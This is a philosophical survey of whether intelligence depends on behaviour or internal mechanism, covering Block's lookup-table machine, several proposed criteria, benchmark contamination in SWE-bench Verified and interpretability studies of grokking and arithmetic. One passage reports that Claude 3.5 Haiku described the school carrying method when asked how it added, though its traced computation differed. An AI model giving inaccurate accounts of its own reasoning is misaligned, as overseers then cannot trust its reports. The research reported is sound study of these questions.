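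Block compares his machine to a two-way radio. A radio also produces sensible replies, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions and answers them. The machine's programmers never hear the judge's questions, so Block says that the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply sensibly.

McDermott doubts that this difference matters. He imagines an actor who takes the test in person, pretending to be Aunt Bertha. He then replaces the actor with a huge crowd of actors, each of whom records a reply to one thing the judge might say next. When the judge speaks, a machine plays the matching recording. The judge is talking to actors in both cases, with a slight delay in the second. The crowd could then work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for every possible conversation before the test begins. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops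 talking to the actors, so he thinks a table made in this way should not be allowed to take the test.

If he is right, intelligent people produced the conversation, so the example shows only that an observer can attribute the intelligence to the wrong party, not that sensible conversation can occur without intelligence.

Block has an answer in a footnote. He says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by a cosmic accident, with nobody to write the replies, because its processing is so elementary. The accidental machine also closes the gap in the argument for psychologism, since its lack of intelligence can't be due to programmers who did the thinking for it.

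But the verdict is less obvious for the accidental machine. The original machine seems stupid partly because we know its programmers did its thinking. The accidental machine had no programmers, so our only reason to call it stupid is that finding a matching string in a list, however long, takes no intelligence. I suspect most people would still accept that reason.

### Does the machine's behaviour give it away?

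In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. He argues that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

Ben-Yami's conclusion is puzzling at first, because Block stipulates that the machine's replies are as sensible as a person's. One way to defend it is to count more than the words as behaviour. When Jones copies moves between two grandmasters, an onlooker who can see both boards will discover the trick without examining his brain. Similarly, someone who watched the programmers at work would know that each of the machine's replies existed before anyone asked the question. She might then say, without looking inside the machine, that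 it was playing back a conversation rather than taking part in one.

If behaviour includes all of this, a behaviourist can explain what is wrong with the machine. But she has to give up the definition that Block attacked, because two systems with the same capacity to reply sensibly could now differ in intelligence. The accidental machine is also a problem for her. It has no programmers to watch, so it is hard to say what in its outward behaviour would show that it isn't intelligent.

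### Could the machine be intelligent after all?

A behaviourist can also accept that the machine is intelligent, as Legg and Hutter do for a lookup table that scores highly on their measure. Block considers what he would say if human minds turned out to work like his machine. He isn't sure, but he allows that he might then have to call the machine intelligent, if "intelligence" refers to whatever process goes on in people. He thinks there is overwhelming evidence that people don't work this way. No one recorded in advance what a person will hear and how they will reply.

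McDermott argues that we can't dismiss the machine's intelligence even if people work quite differently. He assumes that a computer program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would have conscious experiences. The program has a store of knowledge, which includes her husband's name, Herb. At each turn it uses this knowledge to choose a reply to the judge's remark, and updates the store.

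The test lasts only an hour, so the judge can make only a finite number of remarks. An automatic procedure could work out the program's reply to each possible opening remark in advance, and replace that part of the program with an instruction to print the reply. It could then do the same for every possible second remark, and so on to the end of the hour. Programmers use milder versions of this technique to make software run faster. Eventually the program no longer needs its store of knowledge. The name Herb appears in a huge number of separate replies to questions about Aunt Bertha's husband, rather than in one place as a fact about him.

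The result is equivalent to Block's table, and the program's replies never changed throughout. McDermott finds no plausible point at which the program stopped being intelligent, and concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

McDermott also warns against picturing the machine as a person who looks things up. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson compare it to someone who can find square roots only in a printed table and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that the part of the machine that searches the table isn't a person, and that we should consider the whole system. The criticism is fair because almost all of the machine's complexity is in the table.

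The argument about gradual change is less convincing. Someone could turn the carrying adder into the table adder in the same way, by working out its 10,000 sums in advance, but the finished table would not carry digits. The change keeps the input-output function and removes the procedure. Whether it also removes intelligence depends on whether intelligence lies in the function or the procedure, which is the point in dispute.

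The program's intelligence could also decline gradually, rather than disappear suddenly, as the procedure replaces more of its turns with stored replies. After the procedure has replaced ten of the fifty turns, the program still has to work out the other forty.

McDermott disqualifies a table written by actors because it merely transmits their thoughts after a delay. But filling in the table automatically requires working out how the model of Aunt Bertha would react in every possible conversation, which seems to involve running the model or doing something equivalent. If the model thinks when it runs, it has done its thinking before the judge sits down, and the table transmits the model's thoughts just as it would transmit the actors'. McDermott calls the automatic procedure mindless, but he doesn't explain how it could find all the model's replies without repeating the work that produces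 them.

### Impossible cases and practical definitions

Block's machine seems to have all four of Coelho Mollo's marks, at least in conversation. It can discuss any topic, it copes with strange remarks, and it appears to remember Pradeep's name. It is less clear whether it has goals, but its replies serve the goal of keeping up a sensible conversation as well as a person's do.

Coelho Mollo replies that the machine is physically impossible and that he never meant his working guide to cover such contrived cases. His marks are like the symptoms of an illness. A doctor can diagnose measles from a list of symptoms even though someone could imagine a patient with all of them and no virus.

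Coelho Mollo also allows that an intelligent person can fail to show the marks of intelligent behaviour. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be fully aware but too paralysed to show any of them. He says that we then need other grounds for calling her intelligent, such as her belonging to a type that typically behaves intelligently.

The reply works for his purpose, since no crow or robot contains a table of 10¹²⁰ responses. But it isn't an argument against psychologism, because someone who thinks that intelligence depends on internal processing could still accept all four marks as signs of intelligence.

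Stored answers are still a practical problem. A lookup table for an hour of conversation can't exist, but a test with 10,000 possible questions would need only 10,000 stored answers, which would fit easily on a phone. A researcher who relies on the four marks therefore has to test a system on a range of situations too large for anyone to have stored the responses.

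## Which internal processes could make a system intelligent

If Block's lookup table has no intelligence, then a system can behave sensibly without being intelligent, but this doesn't tell us which internal processes would make it intelligent. Block only hints at an answer. He says the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and suggests that richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he says he wishes he could be more specific.

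### Martians and chauvinism

Block's Martians behave just as people do but have different psychological mechanisms. To explain the difference, Block compares two ways to build a machine that draws conclusions from English sentences. One design stores the sentences in English and applies rules of inference to them. The other first translates them into an artificial language that displays their logical form. "Nobody came" looks like "Bob came" in English, for example, but the artificial language might write it as "it is not the case that someone came". The second design needs simpler rules but must also translate the sentences. A long series of such differences between people and Martians would be no reason to call either of them unintelligent.

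Block thinks many philosophers reject psychologism because they wrongly assume it would exclude the Martians, when it needs to rule out only one kind of processing. He also considers a critic who still suspects chauvinism. The critic suggests that the lookup table may lack intelligence but have "shmintelligence", which we lack, and questions whether intelligence is better. Block replies that he excludes the table because of the particular way it differs from us, not merely because it differs. That answers the charge, but he still needs to explain which differences matter. In a footnote he suggests that "intelligence" refers to whatever natural kind our own processing belongs to, if there is just one and it meets some minimal requirement. To include the Martians, that kind would have to include both designs for the inference machine but exclude the table. He doesn't describe such a kind, and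 by the end of his paper he doubts that any positive description fits all intelligent processing, beyond its having some minimal richness.

### Internal representations

The usual view in cognitive science is that intelligent behaviour comes from computing with internal representations. These are states inside a system that stand in for things outside it, and the system uses them to guide its behaviour because they stand in for those things. For example, someone who remembers the layout of a city can work out a detour when a street is closed.

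Coelho Mollo argues that representations alone can't distinguish intelligence, because cognitive scientists also use them to explain habits, perceptual biases and other inflexible behaviour. The desert ant, for example, seems to represent the direction and distance of its nest, but if someone moves the ant, it runs to the wrong place.

He therefore asks what representations would have to do to produce his four marks of intelligent behaviour. Generality requires the system to be able to use stored information in different circumstances, and adaptivity requires it to be able to revise that information through experience. Flexibility requires combining representations in new ways, and goal-directedness requires using them to pursue goals, whether or not the system represents the goals themselves.

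A system could meet these demands with representations that combine as words do, keeping roughly the same meaning in each combination. Anyone who understands "the dog is in the field" and "the cow is behind the door" can also understand "the cow is in the field". The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language of this sort. Coelho Mollo thinks an approximation may be enough, so neural networks could qualify even if their representations overlap and have fuzzy boundaries.

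The demanding version, which requires representations that combine like words, excludes the ant and Block's machine, which stores whole conversations and never takes them apart to make new ones. The hardest case for this version is an animal that navigates by something like a map. A map can guide flexible travel over a large territory, but it can't easily show that food is in one of two places, as a sentence can. The animal would therefore not count as intelligent, even if it found its way skilfully.

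Coelho Mollo avoids this result by restricting the claim. He thinks that demanding kinds of representation help explain the most general and flexible forms of intelligence, while simpler structures may be enough for others. Even then the explanation is partial, because people also rely on their bodies, landmarks, and written notes. This narrower claim is plausible, but it can't define intelligence, and he doesn't offer it as a definition.

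### A finite procedure that generalises without limit

A more ambitious proposal comes from a new reading of the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man runs one and understands none of the conversation.

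Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rulebook must contain a method, because a finite book can't list every answer. A questioner could ask for the product of any two whole numbers, for example, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Choi generalises this into a criterion by which a system "memorises" if it needs more storage for every further answer, and "knows" a domain if one fixed mechanism covers the domain however far it extends.

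He measures the difference by what he calls intelligence density:

density = log₂ *N* / *C*

*N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. In his example, a multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 9 has 81 entries of about 7 bits each, or 567 bits. Adding about 100 bits of rules for carrying and for splitting numbers into digits turns the table into a method of long multiplication.

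| System | Description, in bits | log₂ of outputs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, one-digit numbers | 567 | 6.3 | 0.011 |
| Method, 10-digit numbers | 667 | 66 | 0.1 |
| Method, 100-digit numbers | 667 | 664 | 1.0 |

The method's density keeps rising as the numbers get longer. A table's density falls towards zero as the table grows, because *C* grows with the number of entries while the numerator grows only with the logarithm of that number.

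This criterion excludes a version of Block's machine that no limit on conversation length could exclude. Block imagines programmers who never see the judge's questions but keep adding stored conversations, so the machine never runs out of replies. The criterion excludes this machine because its description would keep growing.

The criterion also excludes some systems that aren't tables. A circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length may carry digits correctly, but longer numbers need a larger circuit. Choi says such a circuit computes sums without knowing addition, whereas a program that repeats the carrying step as often as needed does know it. The circuit and the program may give the same answer for every sum the circuit can handle, so the criterion depends on mechanism as well as behaviour.

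The argument from the Chinese room is weaker than it looks. A test with a time limit allows only finitely many questions, as Block's list of conversations illustrates, so only its size rules out a lookup table. The rulebook could also pass as a person without being able to multiply every pair of numbers. A person asked to multiply two 100-digit numbers in her head would say it was too hard, and a short rule could give that reply to every such question. Searle also had a program in mind from the start. He could agree that the rulebook generalises and still deny that anything in the room understands Chinese.

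Another problem is that the formula has no term for correctness. An adder that drops every carry would give 47 + 85 as 22. Its description would be no longer than a correct adder's, and it would produce about as many different outputs, so its density would grow in much the same way. Choi accepts this and calls a system that generalises wrongly "poorly calibrated" but not unintelligent. Elsewhere he describes knowing as producing correct outputs. Adding that condition to the formula would distinguish the two adders, but someone would then have to supply the standard of correctness, and he wanted a measure that depends only on the system.

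Even with correctness added, the criterion seems to admit a program that types back whatever it receives. Its outputs are as varied as its inputs, its description is tiny, and it always copies correctly. Choi says he knows of no system that meets his criterion and that nobody would call intelligent, but this program seems to be one. He could answer that the program knows copying, as the carrying adder knows addition, but then knowing something is a much smaller achievement than intelligence. He distinguishes knowing from understanding, which involves constructing new procedures for new domains, and leaves understanding for later work. Understanding is closer to what the novelty definition describes.

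Block's simulators are a harder test, because they generalise as widely as a person does. In one version, a robot contains a description of your psychological mechanisms and works out from it what you would say. In another, a tiny person inside the robot works this out from a manual in Chinese, the only language he knows. When someone asks in English for the robot's favourite philosopher, he deduces that you would make the sound "Heraclitus", without understanding the question or the answer. Block doubts that such a robot thinks because, as he explains in a footnote, the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. But the Martians' states may not mirror ours very closely either, so he would need to say how much difference rules out thinking.

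The criterion can also be too strict. Choi says that a chess engine knows chess because it can handle boards of any size, but ordinary chess has a finite number of positions. It would be strange if a grandmaster's knowledge of chess depended on how she would play on a board with a million squares. People's memories are limited too, and Choi has to treat such limits as practical constraints that don't affect what a system knows. That is reasonable when extending a method only takes more paper, but less so when the whole device would have to be redesigned. He applies the distinction unevenly to neural networks. He says in one passage that a network without loops can't know anything because its domain is fixed, but in another that such a network can generalise, and therefore know, even after training.

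### Useful structure on a limited budget

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that internal order isn't enough for intelligence, because crystals, flames and hurricanes form or maintain ordered structures without being intelligent. He defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity to acquire, compress and use structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments, when its energy, time and memory are limited.

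He measures useful structure, acquisition efficiency and adaptive reach separately. Useful structure is the information, in bits, that a system's internal state carries about future conditions that matter to its survival or goals. Acquisition efficiency is the gain in useful structure divided by the energy dissipated in learning. Adaptive reach is the system's average rate of success across environments. A trained system that has stopped learning therefore has no acquisition efficiency, but it may still have a lot of useful structure and high adaptive reach.

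A small calculation shows how the measures work. In each round an agent observes two random bits. One determines which of two actions is right, and the other is irrelevant. Three agents train for eight rounds. The first learns to keep only the relevant bit, the second memorises the right action for each of the four combinations, and the third keeps only the irrelevant bit.

| | Rule learner | Lookup table | Noise memoriser |
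|---|---|---|---|
| Bits stored | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Useful bits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Energy used | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Useful bits per unit of energy | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0 |
| Adaptive reach | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0 |

The unit of energy is the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit. Djordjevic assumed, rather than measured, that each round takes three erasures for the table and two for the other agents, so the rule learner's advantage in efficiency follows directly from that assumption. Its advantage in reach appeared in tests in environments with one to four irrelevant bits.

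The calculation clearly excludes the noise memoriser, but the lookup table is again the hardest case. It has exactly as much useful structure as the rule learner, and both choose correctly every time in training. Only its energy use and its performance in other environments count against it. Block's machine matches a person's performance throughout the hour of conversation, so only resource use would distinguish the two. The proposal would then amount to a limit on resources much like Dennett's, and would not identify what kind of processing is intelligent.

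Compression may still matter for real systems. The rule learner copes with new irrelevant details because it already ignored such details, a simple example of how compression can help with a first response. Djordjevic proposes testing whether useful structure predicts success on unfamiliar tasks better than a system's size or energy use does. But he reports only the small calculation, and says that how to measure useful structure in general remains an open problem.

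His formula counts only information that goes beyond the system's raw history of observations and actions. If this meant its whole history, nothing it had worked out from experience would count, because a memory computed from past observations can't contain more information about the future than the observations themselves. His explanation suggests that he means only the history of the current episode, which would avoid the problem. He also accepts that physics doesn't determine which goals make structure useful, so someone has to choose them.

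### Is intelligence a mechanism at all?

Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that it is a mistake to identify intelligence with a mechanism. They hold that a mechanism is defined by its parts, the parts' activities, and how these are causally organised. If intelligence were a mechanism, then systems with different causal organisations would have different intelligences. They reject this consequence because two people can have quite different brains without differing in intelligence, and an animal may be as intelligent as a person at a particular task. Artificial networks may also be intelligent, despite being organised differently from brains.

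One response is to describe the mechanism more abstractly, leaving out some of the details. Philosophers call this a mechanism sketch. For example, "It adds by carrying digits" fits both an electrical adder and a hydraulic one. Barack and Jaegle give three replies to this response.

They first point out that a sketch is not itself a mechanism, and that one with very little detail may be no different from a disposition. But the defender needs to claim only that an intelligent system must contain some mechanism that fits the sketch. The sketch "it adds by carrying digits" leaves out all the hardware, but it still describes more than a disposition, because the table adder has the same dispositions as a carrying adder with a two-digit keypad and yet doesn't fit it.

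Their second reply is that different sketches may fit systems that behave equally intelligently, so the original problem returns. This is a good objection to requiring any one positive design, as the Martian example shows. It works much less well against a sketch that only excludes something, such as "it does not take every reply from a ready-made list". The reply also seems to assume that equally intelligent behaviour implies equal intelligence, which Block denies.

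The last reply depends on their larger claim that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They argue that even an abstract structure is unlikely to fit every context, because contexts vary so much. Without the larger claim, their argument doesn't rule out an abstract description that excludes certain mechanisms.

Barack and Jaegle also deny that intelligence is a capacity, if having a capacity means meeting a high standard of success. By that standard, someone who makes barely edible pancakes might lack the capacity to make pancakes, whereas intelligence ranges from dismal performance to the best possible. They prefer to call intelligence a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they think it comes in degrees above a low threshold. But they describe an intelligent agent as one that succeeds when it is motivated and conditions allow, which is close to what Block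 means by a capacity, so much of this disagreement is about words. Their definition also seems to count Block's machine as intelligent until its list runs out.

Barack and Jaegle imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease to show that context matters. Otto eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan by making random turns on the regular street grid. Notto gets there efficiently using a notebook of directions. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. Barack and Jaegle compare these cases to a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not alone. They conclude that the disposition to navigate belongs to Otto and the street grid together, or to Notto, his notebook and the city.

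They raise a good objection to this themselves. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. They answer by excluding whatever an agent needs for all kinds of tasks, as Otto needs oxygen for tennis and arithmetic as well as navigation. That doesn't obviously help with the plant, which needs carbon dioxide for photosynthesis in particular. They admit their tests won't settle every case.

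It seems simpler to say that Otto has the disposition and that the street grid helps him exercise it. If Barack and Jaegle are right, no internal process could be the whole of intelligence. They also accept that comparing the intelligence of different agents in different contexts is "ill-posed", so nobody could rank a crow against a computer program on one general scale.

### Mechanism as explanation and evidence

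A middle position leaves mechanism out of the definition of intelligence but uses it to explain intelligent behaviour. Coelho Mollo first asks whether a system's behaviour has the four marks, and only then asks what produces that behaviour. The process might be different in people and in crows.

Block objects to part of this. If scientists found that intelligence requires a particular cognitive structure, and that every creature with that structure can reply sensibly, he thinks we should identify intelligence with the structure and not with the ability to reply. This is persuasive if there is only one such structure. But if people and Martians reply sensibly because of quite different structures, there may be no single one to identify with intelligence, and the middle position looks better.

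Mechanism can also be evidence of what a system would do in untested situations. We can't tell from sums of numbers up to 99 which adder can handle 347 + 285, but we can by looking inside the case. For the same reason, studying how neural networks work internally can matter even to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour. The exception is a case like Block's, where all the behaviour is stipulated in advance, so we learn nothing more about what the machine would say from knowing that it uses a list. Someone who still counts the list against the machine's intelligence is using mechanism as more than evidence of behaviour.

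The novelty definition is only partly behavioural. Under it, we score a system by its responses, but which responses count depends on what the system has stored. Block's machine has a stored reply to everything the judge might type during the hour, so nothing in the conversation is new to it and even its best replies don't count. The definition therefore excludes the machine without requiring representations, an unlimited procedure or compression. But to apply it, we need to know something about what is inside the system or how it got there.

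## Telling recall from generalisation

Suppose nobody has yet used the adder with the stored list of sums. The first customer enters 47 + 85, and the adder shows 132. Its first response would have been correct for any of the other 9,999 sums too.

That is the central problem for a definition of intelligence based on novelty. If a situation counts as new whenever a system hasn't met it before, all 10,000 sums are new to the device, and it gets a perfect score for looking up answers that its maker worked out. If a situation is new only when the system has no stored response to it, the device gets no credit, which seems right. But a carrying adder with a two-digit keypad would give the same answers, and its sums would count as new because it has no stored answers. The customer therefore can't score her device until she knows which kind she has bought, and she can't find that out by pressing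 the keys.

### A record of past exposure

One reply is that a tester needs to know only the device's history, not its mechanism, to tell recall from generalisation. A teacher can set her pupils a new kind of problem without examining their brains, because she remembers what she has taught them. Similarly, researchers can record the examples they use to train a neural network and test it on others.

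A record like this doesn't show built-in content. A log of everything that has happened to the unused adder would be empty. The maker's notes would show that he put 10,000 sums into it, but reading them is just another way to find out what is inside the case. No such notes exist for the baby's blink, which evolved, and Block's accidental machine has no history to record.

A record of exposure can also make a system look less capable than it is, because the system may not have stored everything it met. A pupil who read a proof years ago and forgot it deserves credit for working it out again. The same applies to language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites evidence that these models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but have a limited capacity for memorising.

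Limited memory can sometimes show that a system isn't just recalling stored answers, in the same way that it rules out a table for an hour of conversation. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. No sum is over 198, so each fits in one byte, and a plain list of them takes 10,000 bytes. An adder that gets every sum right with only 1,000 bytes of memory must be working out at least some of its answers. But most tests have too few possible questions for this argument to work.

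### Unseen, altered and longer questions

Researchers usually try to rule out recall by choosing their questions carefully, most simply by holding some out of training. In one study that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained language models only on text in which each verb came right next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form in sentences where many words separated the verb from its subject. They can't have memorised these sentences, because the researchers controlled the training text. Outsiders can't be so sure about a commercial model trained on much of the internet.

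Another method is to alter a familiar question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. A well-known trick question is whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier. If the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers, the usual answer, that they weigh the same, is wrong. Millière and Buckner report that models capable of advanced mathematics have failed on small variations like this, although most of the studies they cite date from 2023 and 2024, several generations of models ago.

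Failing an altered question doesn't prove that a system lacks the general rule. One study found that language models can form a general mechanism for judging syllogisms, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override that mechanism when the conclusion conflicts with known facts. People make similar mistakes, and are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable. Passing doesn't prove that a system has the rule either, because once a type of alteration becomes well known, examples of it may enter the training data.

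Longer questions reveal that the table adder is only recalling answers, because its table has no entry for 347 + 285. The equivalent for language is a sentence with more layers of nesting than any in training. Standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did almost perfectly when they had to put known words into known structures, but failed almost completely on deeper nesting. Later researchers traced much of this failure to accidental features of the test, and the models did significantly better when they removed these features. Some systems also can't be tested this way because they can't accept longer questions, such as an adder with a two-digit keypad.

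Behavioural tests work best when the testers can guess what shortcut the system might be using. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Investigators tested him with and without a crowd, with blinders on and off, and with different questioners. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, so he was evidently reading unintended cues. The investigators could discover this from his behaviour alone, but they had to think of testing him with questioners who didn't know the answer.

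### Programming problems that models had seen

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a bug that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own fix, which must pass a set of hidden tests. Since the projects are public, the original fix may be in the model's training data.

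OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that looked for such exposure. For each problem, GPT-5 spent 15 turns trying to elicit memorised details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. In one case Gemini did so when given only the problem's ID.

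A model that can recite a repair when questioned may not have relied on memory during the test. The audit found better evidence of recall in faulty problems. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them to be seriously flawed. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was a hidden test that required a detail of the original repair, such as the name of a new function that the problem never mentioned. A good programmer would usually fail such a test because she couldn't know that detail.

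GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning included the idea that the project might have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which it had. A question that doesn't contain enough information to determine its answer is a good way to detect recall, because skill alone can seldom produce the right response. This question was underspecified by accident, but a tester could write one like it deliberately.

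OpenAI doesn't report what share of the 500 problems each model had seen. The audit therefore shows that recall contributed to some successes, but not how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, was due to recall.

OpenAI initially recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found less evidence of exposure and no model could reproduce a complete repair word for word. It later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer test's problems are broken. Some hidden tests reject correct repairs, while others accept incomplete ones. A pass or a failure on such problems is poor evidence of skill, even if the model has never seen the answer.

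### From memorising to a general procedure

Test results can mislead in many ways, so some researchers have examined how networks produce their answers. One of the clearest cases is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, a full turn is 113. The ordinary sum of 55 and 71 is 126, which is 13 more than a full turn, so the answer is 13.

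In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

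By studying the strengths of the network's connections, known as weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out its final procedure. The network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric formulas. For numbers *a* and *b*, it rates each possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The rating reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

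A single value of *k* doesn't separate the answers well. If *k* is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a rating of 0.998, while the right answer gets 1. The network adds up the ratings for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 gets about 1.4.

The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five components made its errors larger, while removing everything else made them smaller. They used the same method to follow the network's progress during training:

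| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorised answers build up | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general procedure forms alongside them | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

During the long middle period, the network's results on unseen pairs suggested that it could only memorise, although the general procedure was already forming. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers drowned out the procedure's results. Testing on unseen questions can therefore miss generalisation that is already present.

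The network changed methods because the training process penalised large weights, and the general procedure needed less total weight than the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the network never switched. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that researchers also used the idea that the two methods compete to predict new effects, which experiments confirmed. In one, a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a much smaller set of examples.

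*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The evidence for a general procedure is excellent, but "understanding" may be too generous. The trained network can only add numbers up to 112, with sums wrapping around at 113, and it would need retraining to wrap at 60, as minutes on a clock do. It generalises in the same sense as the carrying adder, which few people would call intelligent. Showing that a system isn't recalling its answers therefore doesn't show that it is intelligent.

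Networks can also reach the same result by different procedures. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites research that found two methods for modular addition, which the researchers named "Clock" and "Pizza". Both are general, so telling recall from generalisation doesn't require deciding which mechanism is correct.

### Addition in a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how a much larger network, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. Two paths work in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other finds its last digit using something like a stored table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

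When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Its explanation did not match the computation they had traced, so a model's account of its own method is weak evidence about whether it recalled an answer or worked it out.

The model's actual method combines recall and calculation. It seems to have stored facts about single digits, as the carrying adder has, and it uses them to add larger numbers. It would be a mistake to call the whole process recall because it includes a table, since nearly every child who can add has memorised that 6 + 9 = 15.

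### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A system can also generalise without learning the principle that people would use. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's path from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained that shape by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and on the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues asked which kind of knowledge a network would acquire from predicting positions.

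A transformer with 109 million weights, trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, made nearly perfect predictions even for solar systems it had not seen (*R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). It was then trained a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. Its predictions were poor, although a network that already relied on Newton's laws should have learned this task easily.

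Next, they searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions in each of five groups of solar systems. They got five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three did not include distance. When they gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions recovered the correct law each time.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the network did after further training rather than inspecting its weights, partly because they doubted that its internal structure would reliably show how it behaves on new data. The network cannot have simply recalled the orbits it predicted, since it had never seen those solar systems. But what it had learned did not carry over to a closely related task. They describe it as behaving as if it had separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

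The failure depended heavily on the set-up. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary symbol. The network therefore had to learn which positions were close together. It did so only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly have calculated a force.

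Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training, and the networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had done. When the researchers also restricted a network to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of force, as Newton's theory would require. This makes sense because, over short intervals, the planet's current and previous positions determine the next one. The data were simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, but the results show that transformers can learn more than the first experiment suggested.

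### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can even give the same output for every input and still differ in how easy they are to modify. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar and colleagues compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had bred one network in each pair by repeatedly choosing the random variations they liked, and the researchers trained the other to produce the same picture by standard methods.

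Changing a single weight in the bred network could alter a meaningful feature, such as how far the skull's mouth opened. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it splits what should be one piece of information into disconnected parts, and "entangled", because parts that should be independent affect one another. They suggest that standard training tends to produce this kind of organisation, but this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

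Both networks calculate the picture from coordinates, so they don't differ in whether they recall or generalise. If the difference between them makes one harder to adapt, it matters for a definition based on learning. It matters less for a definition based on first responses, because for now the two networks respond identically.

### Grzankowski's case for looking inside

Grzankowski argues that researchers should judge whether an AI system is intelligent by studying its internal processes. He criticises a 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They tried to rule out memorised answers by asking for unusual combinations of ideas.

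He thinks this evidence is weaker than the same behaviour would be from a child or a crow. When a child passes a test, we already have good reason to believe that her brain works much like an adult's. Evolution and the study of brains give us similar but weaker evidence about crows. We have no comparable background evidence for a language model, which has also been trained on far more text than any child has read. This is a good point, but it only makes the model's success weaker evidence. Success on a large enough variety of unfamiliar problems could make up for some of the missing background evidence.

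Grzankowski also wants more than flexibility. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, he looks for internal states that carry information about something and that the system has come to use because they carry that information. For example, if a brain state reliably occurs when fruit is overhead, and learning has connected it to reaching because reaching at those times brings food, the state represents fruit and helps to explain the reaching.

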